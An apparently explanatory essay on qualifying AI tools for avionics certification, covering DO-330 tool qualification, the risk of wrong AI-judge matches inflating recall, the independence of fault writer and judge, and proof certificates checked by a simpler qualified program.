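A certifier may receive an AI assessor's score on faults that one model wrote and another graded. AI may also help with the application. Ryan reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the finalists for an award at an EASA event in September 2026 included Xcert AI, which helps engineers with certification requirements. If another AI system were used to test each of these systems, it would need testing too.

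DO-330 limits this regress. According to FAS's *FTP 1009*, a tool that helps to develop or verify a second tool needs qualification only if the second tool is at TQL-1 to TQL-4 and nobody verifies the first tool's output. On that reading, the fault writer and the judge for a TQL-5 assessor need no qualification, although their mistakes directly affect the assessor's score.

People can check the judge's matches. Suppose the judge credits an assessor with finding 96 of 100 faults, but 4 of those matches are wrong. True recall is 92%, so the assessor missed 8 faults instead of 4. Someone who rechecks a random 20 of the 96 matches has a 39% chance of missing all 4 errors, so people should read every match in a certification test of this size.

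If each fault comes with an input that triggers it, the certifier can confirm that the fault is real without trusting whoever wrote it. To check whether the faults resemble natural ones, the certifier needs defects from outside the chain of AI systems.

Pothon describes using separate teams, separate development processes and different technical approaches to keep one error from affecting both an unqualified tool and the qualified tool that checks it. A fault writer, assessor and judge built on the same model would not be independent in this way.

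Formal proof can remove the need to trust the AI system that produced a result. Wagner and Mebsout's *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* describes two case studies of Kind 2, a tool that tries to prove that a system always satisfies a stated property. In the first, they prepared the documents to qualify Kind 2 itself. In the second, Kind 2 wrote out its proof as a certificate, and a separate, qualified program checked it. The proof checker is much simpler than Kind 2, so it is easier to qualify. With this checker in place, an AI system could take over the search for a proof without weakening the result. However, each claim needs its own certificate, which must be small enough to check in a reasonable time.

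The proof covers only the property as written. If an AI system misread a requirement when it wrote the property, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong property. Someone who understands the requirement has to read the property and approve it.
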